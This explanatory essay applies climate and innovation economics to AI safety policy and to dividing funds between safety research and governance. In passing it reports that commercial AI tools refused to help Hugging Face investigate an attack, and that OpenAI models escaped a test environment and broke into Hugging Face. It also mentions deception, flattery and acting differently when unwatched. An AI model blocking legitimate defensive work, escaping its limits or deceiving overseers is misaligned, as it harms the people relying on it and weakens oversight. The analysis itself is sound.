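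The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Courts may have to decide whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

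California's law mainly produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules, and says the state still needs better independent testing and fuller reports of serious incidents. Because a government cannot charge for a risk it cannot measure, this information could be a step towards something more like a price.

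New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Congress had not passed any of its AI bills by late November 2026. A draft bill by Anthropic would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, close, and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has done that much harm.

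A lawsuit may clarify American law sooner. In September, the public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, accusing it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

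### Do rivals benefit from safety research?

Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets provide too little AI safety because a developer pays for it and everyone shares the benefit, so each company or country can wait for others to do the work. Blomquist and colleagues also expect that new methods for understanding how AI systems work or making them more reliable will spread through the field, even if patents delay this, because AI researchers have usually published their papers and code.

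Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, fits this description. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety research, and Anthropic later used the method and published its own results. But the method also made chatbots much more useful, so developers had commercial reasons to pay for it. The shortage of research is probably worse for work that customers do not notice, such as checking whether a model would behave differently if its inputs indicated that nobody was watching.

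*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes the same pattern for AI research in general. When academics or small companies publish a good idea, the leading companies adopt it on a larger scale. This is evidence that knowledge spreads, but not that safety findings spread more than other findings.

The two failures can compound. Suppose five developers could all use a safety finding that costs $30 million to produce and nothing to adopt. At each developer, it would prevent $20 million of harm to outsiders and save the company $2 million, so across all five the finding would be worth $110 million to society.

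| Liability for harm to outsiders | Gain to the developer that pays for the research | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $28 million |
| Full | $22 million | $8 million |

Liability makes the research much more attractive, but a single developer still gains less from the research than it costs. The five developers could split the cost, but each does better if the other four pay.

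If a developer stood to save more than $30 million, it would do the research alone and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues consider this possibility for powerful states, which may value AI safety enough to provide it regardless of what others do. Developers also have a reason to give their findings away, since an accident at a rival can hurt them. That helps findings spread, but it does not fund the research.

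Safety findings may also spread too little. Some safety work makes AI more capable, so companies and governments may keep that work secret to protect an advantage. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of its models' actions for other researchers to study. He also asked for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. In effect, he asked for a spillover and a research subsidy instead of compensation.

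The case for a shortage of AI safety research therefore rests mostly on theory and examples. Economists have estimated how much of an invention's value its inventor keeps, and how often other inventors cite clean patents. An equally good case for AI would require data on how much developers spend on safety, who uses the results, and how much the developers gain from them.

### What happens when computing power costs more?

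AI developers need large amounts of computing power, or compute, so a government could try to slow a dangerous race by making compute more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when this would make a disaster less likely. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning the race, and safety. A disaster hurts every developer, but each considers only its own loss.

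performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and *α* and *β* measure how much each improves with more compute. The last parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. The safety score gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a score of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

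When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, which makes the threshold 1, and each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The table shows how that chance changes if a developer buys more or less compute while keeping the same split between performance and safety.

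| *θ* | Half as much compute | Same compute | Twice as much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 90% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 90% | 86.4% |

A high price on compute reduces safety work as well as performance. If *θ* is 2, the less capable system is so much easier to make safe that the developer needs less safety work, but if *θ* is 0.5, losing the safety work matters more. A carbon price doesn't have this problem because it charges only for emissions, whereas charging for all compute is more like taxing a power company's wind farms along with its coal plants.

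Nobody knows the true value of *θ*. Jensen and colleagues thought a strong conflict between safety and performance was probably more likely, which implies a high value. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to align with what users intend, which implies a low or even negative value. The July breach supports a high value, since a weaker model could not have escaped the test environment, but one accident cannot settle the question.

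The model also allows subsidies that make compute cheaper for a single developer. A small subsidy can increase the risk of disaster, but a large enough one drives the risk towards zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner is free to concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also wanted the most powerful system possible might keep spending on performance.

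Subsidising the most careful developer does not always help either. If two developers differ only a little in how difficult they think safety is, helping the more cautious one can increase the overall risk, because the other cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, rather than by proving them mathematically.

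These subsidies also differ from research grants, which can require safety work, because a developer can use the subsidized compute to improve performance instead. In this model, one developer's safety research does not help another, so the model covers the race between developers but leaves out knowledge spillovers.

### Can policy change what AI researchers work on?

In models of directed technical change, researchers work on whatever pays best until policy changes the rewards. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a similar problem for AI. Governments should encourage research in general because of its spillovers but discourage work on harmful technology, often before they know which technology will be harmful. They suggest that universities may be better placed than companies to do safety work that brings little profit, but universities can't afford as much computing power as the leading companies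 and lose researchers to their higher salaries.

Bryan and Teodoridis also warn that early regulation can push research in the wrong direction. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate nuclear power, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. They therefore prefer liability after the fact to bans in advance, except for specific harms that regulators can foresee and prevent. This advice is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for, but much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt it.

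The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more selective approach, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper and gave low-emission technology as an example. They wanted governments and funders to consider how technologies affect one another's risks, and to change the order in which those technologies arrive.

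Suppose an AI system that can break into most computer networks will arrive in 2030, and the tools to defend against it in 2033, leaving the world exposed for three years. Research that brings the defence forward by two years cuts this to one year, and so does regulation that delays the attacking system by two years. Speeding up all AI research so that both arrive two years earlier leaves the gap at three years.

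Clean energy reduces risk by replacing fossil fuels. AI safety research mostly makes a risky technology safer without replacing it, so it is more like the filters in the 2012 climate model, where research subsidies had to be permanent. Safety research that also makes AI more capable could bring both dates forward without narrowing the gap between them.

Restrictions can also delay the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers.

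## Where does the climate model fail for AI risk?

The climate models assume that a government can measure the harmful activity, charge the same amount for each unit and leave the rest to firms. Several of these assumptions fail for AI risk, and each one supports a different result of the models.

### A tax with nothing to measure

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, and a power company can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns. AI risk has no such unit. One system might help a hacker and another might help someone make a pathogen, and nobody can measure the two risks on the same scale.

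Governments could tax something measurable instead. *AI Cap-and-Trade* lists the electricity that data centres use, the carbon emissions from AI, and the number of calculations each company performs. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing the use of AI models by the token, the small unit of text a model processes. They designed it for economic risks such as lower living standards and shrinking tax revenue, not for dangerous systems. The tax would be the same for a harmless translation and a hacking attempt of equal length.

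A carbon price was the cheapest single policy because it rewards every way of avoiding a tonne of emissions. A tax on computing power rewards only using less of it, so a company that makes the same computation safer still pays the same tax. Regulators would also have to guess the rate, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax set below the true harm leaves part of the externality unpriced.

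Tradable permits have a similar problem. According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed limits may work better than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If a company could offset a more dangerous biology model by making its coding assistant safer, total risk might rise.

A government could instead charge for an event it can observe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that developers of very advanced AI put up money before release and lose it if they release a system without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong. A penalty charged only after a disaster could not be collected if nobody survived.

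Insurance could also put a price on risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay damages in the usual sense. But it warns that courts would struggle to trace some harms to one developer when many AI agents interact.

### Rules that depend on research

In the earlier example of the $10 million research project, the government could set a $50 carbon tax without knowing anything about the project. But to require that an AI system not deceive its operators, a regulator needs a test for deception, and developing one is AI safety research. Safety certification needs such tests too.

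For AI risk, research and regulation are still different instruments in Tinbergen's sense, because they have different effects. But regulators can't set regulation properly without results from research, so policy can't simply assign one instrument to each problem, as the climate model does with a carbon price for emissions and a subsidy for research. Carbon taxes also needed climate science, but a rough estimate of the damage from a tonne of emissions was enough to start.

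Regulators can also set rules before good measurements exist. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) gave the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water. Measuring how much pollution seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has adopted a particular anti-pollution technology. An AI regulator could similarly check whether a company has isolated its test systems from the internet. Rules like this give companies no reason to do more than the minimum, and they may require the wrong precautions.

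### When developers and regulators disagree

A coal plant owner who thinks climate change is a hoax still pays a carbon tax of $50 a tonne, and so makes the same cuts as any other owner. The effect of liability for AI damage depends much more on what the developer believes. Suppose a new system would earn $2 billion, and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that it will do $50 billion of damage. By the regulator's estimate, the expected damage is $5 billion, so the system should not be released. A developer that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only $500 million in damages, so it releases the system.

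*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement. A developer can sell its system to everyone immediately or try it on a limited group first. A trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer can then withdraw it. Developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each one is.

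If everyone agreed about the risks, making developers pay for the damage they cause would lead to the best outcome. When people disagree, the regulator could charge for expected damage in advance, but the right charge depends on the developer's beliefs. Optimistic developers would have to pay more, so they would pretend to be worried.

If all developers face the same tax rate, some will run trials of the wrong size. Suppose quadrupling the number of users in a trial doubles the chance of learning whether the system is safe, and the best trial has 10,000 users. If a tax leads one developer to choose 10,000, a developer that expects to gain twice as much from the results will choose 40,000. A limit of 10,000 users keeps both trials at the best size. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the model, this two-stage policy achieves the best outcome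 without the regulator knowing what developers believe.

This undermines the climate result that a charge equal to the damage is enough to correct the externality, but only for a constant tax per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that takes all the revenue of developers who choose the wrong trial size would also work, though such a tax is effectively a limit. They also cite a 2025 finding by Joshua Gans that taxes set in advance achieve the best outcome in a model without hidden beliefs. The choice between taxes and limits therefore depends partly on how much developers and regulators disagree.

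The paper has not been peer reviewed. It judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, and if the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy blocks useful systems. The model also assumes that a trial does harm in proportion to its number of users, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test with no customers. In the model, trials lose their value if a release cannot be reversed, so the regulator should either allow or forbid each system.

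### Charges, limits and disasters

Weitzman mainly asked whether a government that is unsure about costs should set a price or a quantity. Suppose the government charges the coal plant from the earlier examples $50 a tonne and expects it to cut 500,000 of its million tonnes. Each tonne then turns out to cost $20 more to cut than expected, so the plant cuts only 300,000. If each tonne does $50 of damage, that is the right response, because making the plant cut the other 200,000 tonnes would cost $12 million and prevent only $10 million of damage.

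Now suppose emissions are harmless up to 500,000 tonnes, but anything more causes a $100 million disaster. Under the $50 charge, the plant emits 700,000 tonnes and the disaster happens. A limit of 500,000 tonnes would have prevented it for an extra $12 million.

Weitzman derived an approximate formula for the choice:

advantage of a price over a limit = *σ*² × (*C* − *B*) ÷ 2*C*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the cost of cutting one more tonne, *C* is how steeply that cost rises as the plant cuts more, and *B* is how steeply the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls. Suppose the cost of cutting one more tonne is equally likely to be $20 higher or lower than expected, and *C* is $100 per million tonnes. If every tonne does the same damage, *B* is zero and a price is worth $2 million more than a limit on average. If *B* is $400 per million tonnes, a limit is worth $6 million more on average.

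Climate change is usually closer to the first case, because one year's emissions add little to the CO2 already in the atmosphere. AI could be closer to the second. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period in which AI systems go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the risk that people permanently lose control of AI starts below 0.5 percent a month. By the end, one more month at the level reached would carry a risk of about 70 percent. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than from measurements. If they are even roughly right, economists' usual preference for a price does not apply to AI.

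The case for a limit is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. Suppose the threshold in the coal example is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a million tonnes. Each tonne then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $100 million disaster, so the expected damage is $100 for every tonne, and a price is again better than a limit. A limit is most useful when regulators have at least a rough idea of which AI systems are too dangerous, and finding that out takes research.

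### Waiting to find out

In most of the climate models, delay makes outcomes worse. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that waiting can be valuable if a new technology might turn out to be harmful and hard to abandon.

In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology has disastrous uses, which would take 20 years on average to appear. When they appear, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that such uses exist, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others later.

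Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Faster progress is a reason to wait longer because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. This holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. If the damage would be small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

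A carbon price can be uniform because every tonne of carbon does the same damage, but the damage from AI can vary by industry. A uniform tax on AI delays adoption but cannot change which industries adopt first. Social media companies could be among the first, because AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for them even if it is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a different tax for each industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones.

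The model's main weakness is its assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If problems appear only with use, people learn little from a long wait. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Joshua Gans showed in 2024 that learning through use can justify faster adoption if the adoption can be reversed. The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations based on assumed risks, so they are not a recommended timetable for AI.

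### Safety as part of the same system

A solar panel can replace a coal plant, but safety is often a property of the AI system itself. Customers cannot use safety instead of capability, so an elasticity of substitution below 1 may fit better than the value of 3 in the earlier climate example.

That would reverse researchers' incentives in the 2012 climate model. In the earlier example, clean research earned only about 16 percent as much as dirty research. With the same productivity gap but an elasticity of 0.5, research on the lagging technology would earn about 59 percent more than research on the leading one. If safety were behind, researchers would move to it without a subsidy.

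AI companies do not seem to behave this way. Gan's scenario assumes a leading developer uses half its computing power for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety research. A likely explanation is that customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people, whereas the climate model assumes buyers pay for both inputs. Liability or regulation could create demand for this kind of safety, and neglecting it would then become more expensive as systems became more capable.

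In the climate model, a temporary research subsidy can be enough, but this result does not carry over to AI risk. Safety research, like the pollution filters in the earlier comparison, needs support for as long as the market neglects it. The model's bleakest result, that only an end to growth prevents disaster when the elasticity is below 1, also does not carry over, because it assumes that each unit of dirty energy always causes the same pollution, whereas safety research can make each AI system less harmful.

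Some AI products can replace one another. A laboratory might use a specialised model to predict the shapes of proteins instead of a general system that can also write code and browse the internet. In markets like this, the elasticity could be high, and a temporary push toward safer products might be enough, but without one the riskier product may win. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that safety checks can make AI agents slower and more expensive to run, putting the safer ones at a disadvantage. It suggests safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

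### Safety research that sells the product

Research on solar panels makes coal less competitive, but AI safety research can make a risky product more attractive. The best-known example is the human feedback method described earlier. In the 2017 paper, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula.

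OpenAI later applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November, it released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, and other companies hurried to release competing chatbots. Critics argue that this research, which was meant to make AI safer, sped up the race to build it. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, argued in 2023 that simpler training methods would have worked nearly as well, so the effect on the race was small. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the method.

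A safety technique can therefore increase total harm, just as a more efficient engine can increase total fuel use. If a technique reduces the harm from each use of AI by 40 percent but doubles the amount of use, total harm rises by 20 percent. Such a technique reduces total harm only if use grows by less than two-thirds.

But commercial value gives developers a reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on AI models lose money when the models are unsafe, so they pay developers more for safer ones. Competition between these companies generally leads to more investment in safety. The paper's model leaves out catastrophic risk, where customers' incentives to pay for safety are probably weakest.

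Safety work can also slow deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model while the company learned about the risks. These examples show that the effect can go either way, but not which direction is more common.

A limit on total risk would make this problem less serious. Gan considers a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, with developers slowing down when they reach it. At the ceiling, better safety research lets them develop new systems faster but leaves the monthly risk unchanged, much as a wind subsidy leaves emissions unchanged under a fixed cap. Total risk can still fall, because the dangerous period is shorter.

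### Months instead of decades

The 2012 climate model moves in five-year steps. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in each step. Estimates published in 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every three to four months. An AI rule could therefore be out of date before it takes effect, whereas a carbon tax can start low and rise over decades.

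Climate models also usually assume many firms. Weitzman showed that a price becomes more attractive relative to a quantity limit as the number of independent producers grows, because a price shifts emissions cuts to the producers with the lowest costs. Gan's scenario has only three leading AI companies. If they use similar technology, their costs probably rise and fall together, so a price would gain little from this shifting.

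International rivalry is a problem in both fields. Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation only in rich countries might prevent a climate disaster if clean and dirty technology are close substitutes. But a country that slows its AI companies may lose its lead to a rival that takes fewer precautions.

Gan represents this rivalry as a deadline. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival catches up if it takes more than 12 months longer, so developers have 30 months. To stay under the risk ceiling, they have to halve the final system's risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if they put all their computing power into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

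Slowing AI development can increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous system and are no better protected. In the climate models, a carbon price usually reduced emissions even without new research, but a delay in AI development helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

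Rapid growth in computing power also makes delay less harmful in one respect. In the climate models, waiting let dirty technology get further ahead. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends a year on safety research can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. The 75 percent is far above the 5 to 10 percent medians that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure would not change the minimum productivity, though, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

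## What do the climate results imply for dividing AI safety money?

The climate results are a reason to expect that AI safety research and AI governance are both worth funding, but they don't show how to split a budget between them. The models give the best tax and subsidy rates for a government, and those rates have little to do with how much it spends. In Fischer and Newell's model, the carbon price raises money for the government, while a research subsidy costs it money. A donor who copied that government's spending would give everything to research and nothing to regulation, even though the carbon price produces most of the emissions cuts.

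The same is true of AI policy. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines make developers invest more in safety without any public money, but they lower the profits from AI and may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise safety investment and profits, but they need funding.

An AI donor is in the same position as a climate foundation, able to buy research directly but only a better chance of regulation.

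Searches in late 2026 turned up no published model that derives a split of AI safety money from the climate results. The closest is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which divides a developer's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. It compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research, and picks the source that removes more danger per unit of service customers lose. In its main scenario, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. But the model assumes a regulator who can enforce the split, while a donor first has to consider whether there will be one.

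### The value of the next grant

Gan's comparison illustrates the general rule that a funder should move money from one use to the other until the last dollar does equal good in both. Comparing the total value of each use isn't enough, because most of that value may come from money that others have already spent.

Suppose successful research alone is worth 2, regulation alone is worth 6, both together are worth 10, and neither is worth 0. These are invented numbers. If *q* is the chance that research succeeds, *p* is the chance of regulation, and the two are independent, then

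expected value = 2*q* + 6*p* + 2*pq*

The last term is there because research and regulation together are worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values. Research is worth 2 without regulation and 4 with it, so its success is worth 2 + 2*p* on average. Success in regulation is worth 6 + 2*q* on average.

Suppose a funder has $10 million for one more grant. If research is scarce, it has a 20 percent chance of success, and the grant adds 10 percentage points. If research is already well funded, it has an 80 percent chance, and the grant adds only 2 points. An advocacy grant of the same size raises the odds of regulation by a tenth, which changes the probability most when regulation is about as likely as not. The last two columns show how much advocacy would have to raise the chance of regulation to do as much good as the research grant.

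| Current chance of regulation | Rise from an advocacy grant | Rise needed if research is scarce | Rise needed if research is well funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 3.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points | 4.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 0.8 points | 5.9 points | 1.0 points |

Regulation alone is worth three times as much as research alone, yet the research grant is better in four of the six cases. It is better whenever research is scarce, and also when regulation is very likely to pass anyway. The advocacy grant is better when research is well funded and the chance of regulation is 10 or 50 percent. If regulation and research each have a 50 percent chance, the two grants are equally good when the research grant adds about 5.6 points, and the research grant is better if it adds more.

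The answer also depends on whether research and regulation make each other more valuable. If both together were worth only 7, research would be worth 2 without regulation but only 1 with it. A funder would then treat research as insurance in case regulation fails, as some climate donors treat innovation. In the coal plant example, research wasn't worth its cost under a weak tax, which suggests that stronger regulation can instead make research more valuable. Nobody has measured which case better describes AI.

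Some regulation is also worth less than 6. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and others that adapt it for particular uses. It finds that a weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting companies can make the final products less safe than having no standard. If a third of the laws that advocacy could pass each did 3 units of harm, the average value of a law on its own would fall from 6 to 3. An advocacy group's judgement about which bills to support may therefore matter as much as its chance of passing them.

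### How much money is there, and where does it go?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. Manifund is itself a platform for making grants in public.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Research, security, training and policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
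| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly advises large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Both restrictions on AI and technical safeguards |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million | Mostly early-stage projects and individuals |

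These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The true totals may be lower, because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. Several of the 2026 figures are plans, and Macroscopic's covers everything it funds, including animal welfare.

The figures also don't separate research from governance. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). It forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026 but gives no figure for governance. Subtracting $351 million from Manifund's $409 million would not give one either, because the two totals come from different records.

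Some organisations also fit both categories. FAR.AI, a technical research group, has secured more than $30 million in new funding and plans to use part of it to start a technical governance division, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Staff counts do separate the two. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count covers only organisations the author could find, and one reader thought dozens were missing. The money may be split less equally than the staff, because technical researchers also need computing power, which can cost more than their salaries.

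Government spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research, has more than £27 million, but its backers also include companies and foundations. AI Forge, an American government programme, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million. Neither figure includes what governments pay regulators and diplomats to work on AI, which would count as governance.

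Developers disclose little about their safety spending. Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't include a figure for safety research. In a blog post, the company said that safety received 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in computing power in the first half of the year. If the 6 percent applied to all of that, Anthropic would have spent about $360 million on computing power for safety in six months, more than half of what the listed foundations gave in all of 2025. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single week and on the company's own definition of safety.

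According to Mentat, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading developers, or 3.4 percent of their employees. She put about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) quotes her calling safety investment "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems.

All this spending is tiny compared with what some economists think is justified. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even if one gives no weight to future generations. His result depends on how well the spending works, and he doesn't address how to divide the money. But if he is even partly right, both uses are short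 of money, and a donor is choosing which shortage to reduce first.

### The case for research

Economists' best argument for funding research is that nobody else will pay for enough of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers could make developers safer but would still leave too little exploratory research, which has large upfront costs. For example, designing an AI system with a mathematical guarantee of safety might take scientific breakthroughs, and a developer's insurer would get only a small part of the benefit.

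Research can also begin now, whatever governments do. In Gan's model, safety knowledge is most valuable early because it reduces the danger in every month that follows. Coefficient Giving makes a related argument for growing quickly. Its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. In 2026, it approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

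None of these reasons comes from climate economics, and the argument for speed applies to governance too. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy work and says staff time is its main constraint. If it has too few people who can judge policy grants, it might do best to spend its next dollar in one area and assign its next employee to another.

### The case for governance

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing undermines AI safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI systems and to use it for safety research. Competition also draws staff and computing power into making systems more capable. Regulation that slows the race would therefore make each research grant more productive, as in the example where regulation and grants together are worth 10.

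Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, lists speed limits, liability laws, data centre certification and off-switches among his priorities. The fund also supports technical work, such as controls built into AI hardware, so he isn't funding only governance.

Advocacy may also have been unusually promising in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. If that moved the chance of regulation closer to 50%, the table suggests each advocacy grant became more valuable. But public attention can also make a law so likely to pass that one more grant makes little difference.

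Two proposals use environmental or innovation economics to support regulation. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare AI with environmental problems and recommend caps on resources to limit rebound. They argue more broadly for replacing a growth-oriented economy, which goes well beyond the two market failures. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) draws on Arrow's argument that markets produce too little knowledge, and would make developers publish small versions of their best models for outside researchers to study. An advocacy grant that helped pass such a rule would produce research as well as regulation, at little public cost.

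Jones has also suggested taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). This resembles the 2010 proposal for a very small carbon price to fund energy innovation. Stavins's objection to that proposal applies here too, because a tax just high enough to fund research would do little to slow a dangerous race.

### Who else is giving?

The marginal rule applies to the whole field, so an individual donor doesn't have to fund both research and governance. If other donors have already paid for the best research, a new donor may do more good by giving everything to governance, or the reverse.

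Some money is also better suited to one use than another. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so people would have reason to distrust its campaigns on AI regulation, but less reason to distrust its grants for cyber defence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that its policy funding stays independent.

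This could matter more if AI companies' employees and founders become large donors. Anthropic's seven founders each intend to sell about $250 million of shares when the company goes public, and have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 percent of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If most of this money goes to technical research, independent donors will have more reason to fund governance. They can't count on this money yet, because nobody knows how much will arrive or when.

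### What if AI does the research?

Automation could change the value of research grants faster than new donors do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small AI model, tested them and shared the results. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

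The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours allowed. These figures leave out the hardware for training and testing the models.

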